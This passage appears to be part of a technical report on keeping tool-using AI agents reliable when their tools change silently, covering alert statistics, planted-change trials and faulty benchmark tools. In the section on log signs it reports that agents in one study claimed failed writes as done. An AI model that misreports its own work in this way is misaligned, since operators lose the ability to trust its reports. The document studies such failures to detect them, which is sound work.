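Some habits make an agent less vulnerable to silent changes even when it doesn't detect them. The simplest is to set important arguments explicitly instead of relying on defaults. Researchers have tested this in individual cases. Writing `private: true` removed the risk in GitHub's server, and agents that always specified who should get a reply were unaffected when the mail service changed its default.

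Passing values explicitly protects only against changed defaults. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* found that changes to how code handles values the caller supplies were slightly more common. In *Who Broke Me?*, the chat-bot plugin passed an explicit count to lodash, and the new version of lodash ignored it.

Setting a value explicitly can also preserve a bad result. If the newsgroup script had set `gamma` to scikit-learn's old default, its accuracy would have stayed at the level of guessing after the upgrade.

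An agent also shouldn't fill in every argument it sees. When Li and colleagues showed models all 20 parameters of the people-search service, the models filled in 5.4 on average for a task that needed three. One model wrote `*` in every field, a wildcard that isn't in the documentation. An agent would do better to explicitly set only the arguments that determine who receives something, who can see it, how much it costs or when it happens.

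A second habit is to store a version and date with every remembered call. Xu and colleagues tested versions but not dates. They added a line to the agent's memory file that gave the service's version when the agent wrote the file. After a change, the share of agents that searched the documentation before writing rose from 24% to 44%, but success rose only from 72% to 77%. Putting the current documentation next to the notes raised success to 89%.

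A label might work better if the host, rather than the model, used it. The host could store the tool's fingerprint with each note and withhold the note once the fingerprint no longer matches. This is only a proposal. Du calls version tracking for such records essential but rarely implemented. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar life cycle for skills, the reusable procedures that agents store, which includes storing them with versions, monitoring them for drift, and revising or retiring those that stop working.

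The third habit, discarding notes when a definition changes, also lacks a direct test. But Xu and colleagues' agents without experience show roughly what would happen. Let *p* be the chance that the notes are wrong, *s* the success rate with wrong notes and *d* the success rate without notes. Agents with correct notes nearly always succeeded, so keeping the notes gives a success rate of about 1 − *p*(1 − *s*). Discarding them is better if

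*p* > (1 − *d*)/(1 − *s*).

| What changed, and where the agent could read about it | Success with outdated experience | Success without experience | Discard if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, structure or allowed values; tool definition and documentation | 49% | 100% | 0% |
| Meaning of a number; documentation only | 42% | 88% | 21% |
| Meaning of a number; nowhere | 23% | 63% | 48% |

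The agent loses almost nothing by starting again if the definition and documentation are complete. Otherwise, correct notes are valuable, and a reworded description is a poor reason to delete them. These rates come from experience in the same conversation. Outdated notes in a memory file did less harm, so the last two thresholds would probably be higher for them.

The host should also discard only the notes about how to call the tool. When the next task depended on other facts in the notes, such as who was on a review panel, Xu and colleagues' agents succeeded in at most 10% of tasks without those facts.

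### How many alerts are real

Because most tools don't change in a given week, even a fairly accurate check can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose an operator checks 200 tools every week and 1% of them have changed. The check detects 80% of changes and wrongly flags 2% of unchanged tools. Then:

- Two tools have changed, and the check flags 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 of them on average.
- The other 198 tools produce 198 × 0.02 = 4 false alerts.
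- The share of alerts that are real is 1.6/(1.6 + 4) = 29%.

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how often tools change. It is 4% if 0.1% of tools change each week, and 68% if 5% do.

A second check on every flagged tool can remove most of the false alerts, but only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

| Procedure | True alerts per week | False alerts per week | Share of alerts that are real | Changes missed per week |
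|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.6 | 4.0 | 29% | 0.4 |
| Second check with the same accuracy and independent errors | 1.3 | 0.1 | 94% | 0.7 |
| Same calls repeated, where half the false alerts have a lasting cause | 1.6 | 2.0 | 44% | 0.4 |

The second row has fewer alerts but more missed changes, because a real change now raises an alert only if two imperfect checks both detect it. That may be acceptable for the search tool. For the payment tool, the host should suspend payments after the first alert and use the second check only to decide whether to resume them.

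The last row assumes that repeating the calls always confirms a real change. Repeating them also confirms any false alert whose cause persists. *ProbeID* describes a case in which a rename on the researchers' own computer permanently altered the output of a folder-listing tool. A better second check would use different evidence, such as the release notes or a call from another machine.

*ProbeID*'s survey of real tools gives some idea of whether these assumptions are realistic. The researchers saved responses from 59 read-only tools on 16 MCP servers and repeated the same calls 11 times over 11 weeks. Seven tools changed, although their servers' version numbers stayed the same. This averages about 1% a week, but the changes didn't arrive steadily:

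- Three were weather tools, which reported new weather.
- One recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its results drifted further from the originals until, by day 55, they were as different as the researchers' measure allowed.
- Three changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers, because the new installation included a different version of a library that words error messages.

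After one day, a simple comparison would have flagged 12 tools. Only four of them had changed by more than their normal variation, and three of those were the weather tools.

The researchers later applied the lighter check to the final set of responses. It flagged three of the seven changed tools (43%) and one of the other 52 (1.9%). The false-alarm rate is close to the 2% assumed above, but the detection rate is about half the assumed 80%. If the calculation used 43% instead of 80%, 18% of alerts would be real. Three of the four missed tools had a single saved call, too few for the check to raise an alert.

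Checking only what the agent relies on can also reduce false alarms. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, a system that extracts the assumptions a stored skill depends on and tests only those. Automated tests without this restriction had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases without a relevant change, and when it searched for real changes, at least 86% of its reports were correct. Identifying the broken assumption also raised the share of repairs that succeeded in one round from 10% to 78%.

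### Planting changes to test the checks

An operator can test the checks by making known changes to copies of the agent's tools, then measuring how many changes the checks detect, how long detection takes, and how often they raise false alarms. Some changes should be visible in the tool's definition, such as a renamed field or a new stated default, and others should be hidden, such as a switch from minutes to seconds that the definition doesn't mention. To measure false alarms, the operator should also include unchanged tools and harmless edits, such as a reworded description. If the operator can't edit a remote tool's code, a program between the agent and the server can alter the calls or responses.

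Checks need separate scores for visible and hidden changes. A fingerprint of the whole definition should catch every visible change and no hidden ones, so its overall score depends only on the mix of changes in the trial. It would score 90% if nine in ten changes were visible, and 50% if half were.

Small trials give imprecise results. If a check finds 16 of 20 planted changes, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 2%, the operator needs about 150 independent runs on unchanged tools with no alarms.

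A check can miss a change by chance or because none of its saved calls can trigger it. If a weekly check has a 20% chance of missing a change on each run, it will probably find the changes it misses a week or two later, and the average delay is a little over five days. But the check will never find a change that its saved calls can't trigger. An average over detected changes leaves these cases out, so the operator should count them separately.

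*ProbeID* includes a trial of this kind with a working agent. The researchers took 16 tasks from the MCP-Bench benchmark and replaced the servers with altered ones that had identical definitions. They then repeated the agent's calls on the original servers to see which results had been wrong.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a wrong result | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
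| Tasks with at least one wrong result | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

The benchmark's own score wouldn't have revealed any of this, because every task counted as a success in both cases. All 20 remaining errors came from two tools that the test calls couldn't properly exercise. One calculates a property of a stored table of numbers, but the test calls named tables that didn't exist, so both versions returned the same error, and more calls of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

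### When the test tools don't do what they say

Tools from existing benchmarks can be used for such trials, but some already behave differently from their definitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the definitions of 34 tools in four agent benchmarks with what the code does. They confirmed seven faults in the tools and one in a grading program.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent writes to a record, the benchmark returns a message that the request "executed successfully", but no record changes. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grading program relies on the same message without checking the record. An operator who used this benchmark to test read-back, which means rereading a record to confirm a write, would find every write missing even before introducing a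 change for the check to catch.

In AgentDojo, a security benchmark, the researchers extended the audit to all 25 tools that change stored data. At least five don't work as their definitions describe. One edits scheduled bank payments. It can make a one-time payment recurring, but it ignores a request to make a recurring payment one-time and still reports that it updated the payment.

A fault in a test tool can also make an agent's score wrong. In tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line should reject inactive lines, but its developers had disabled that check. Researchers built 1,120 runs in which the agent suspends a line, adds data and reactivates the line. The benchmark gave all 1,120 full marks with the faulty tool and failed all of them after the researchers restored the check. The runs were designed to expose the fault, so they don't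 show how often agents run into it. None of the ten reference solutions the researchers replayed for this fault and another triggered either one.

Operators should compare each test tool with its definition before planting changes, and judge results by the stored data rather than the tool's reply.

The audit also shows how planting faults can expose weaknesses in a checker. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted 51 faults in real benchmark tools, and their own checking program detected 11 and missed 33. The other seven runs ended in errors or couldn't be scored. In 29 of the 33 misses, the program had a rule that covered the fault, but no test call revealed a difference.

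The program raised 25 alerts on planted faults, some of them in a small practice set, and none was false. But it flagged two of five harmless cases that the researchers had designed to look like faults. In one, a call set a passenger's baggage to the number already on the booking, and the program wrongly flagged the tool for ignoring the argument. Without such difficult cases, the measured false-alarm rate would have been zero.

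### Signs that a setup is failing

Between trials, an operator can look for trouble in the agent's ordinary logs.

| Sign | Possible cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports writes as done without reading them back | It is trusting the tool's reply | Read back a sample of recent writes |
| A search suddenly returns nothing | The service no longer recognizes a value | Repeat a saved search with a known answer |
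| Adding a filter changes nothing | The service ignores the filter | Try a value that should exclude most results |
| Every test call returns an error | The calls never reach the tool's real function | Replace them with calls that have worked |
| The checks raise no alerts for months | They may be reading an old copy | Check the date of the copy, then plant a change |

The first sign is common. Xu and colleagues' agents reported nearly all their failed writes as done, so a high rate of reported success is little evidence that a setup works. The second and third signs are weaker evidence, because a search can have no matches and a filter can happen to exclude nothing. A sudden rise in either, relative to the same tool's past results, is more informative than a single case.

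A tool that fails on every test call can look stable. In *ProbeID*'s survey, 35 tools gave the same responses each time during the first round of calls, but ten of them returned only errors.

Bharti found an example of the last sign in a program that screens registry descriptions for security problems. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 (4%) were about text that the registry no longer published. About half of these had been out of date from the start, because the program was reading an old copy of the registry. It no longer issues verdicts based on copies more than 24 hours old.
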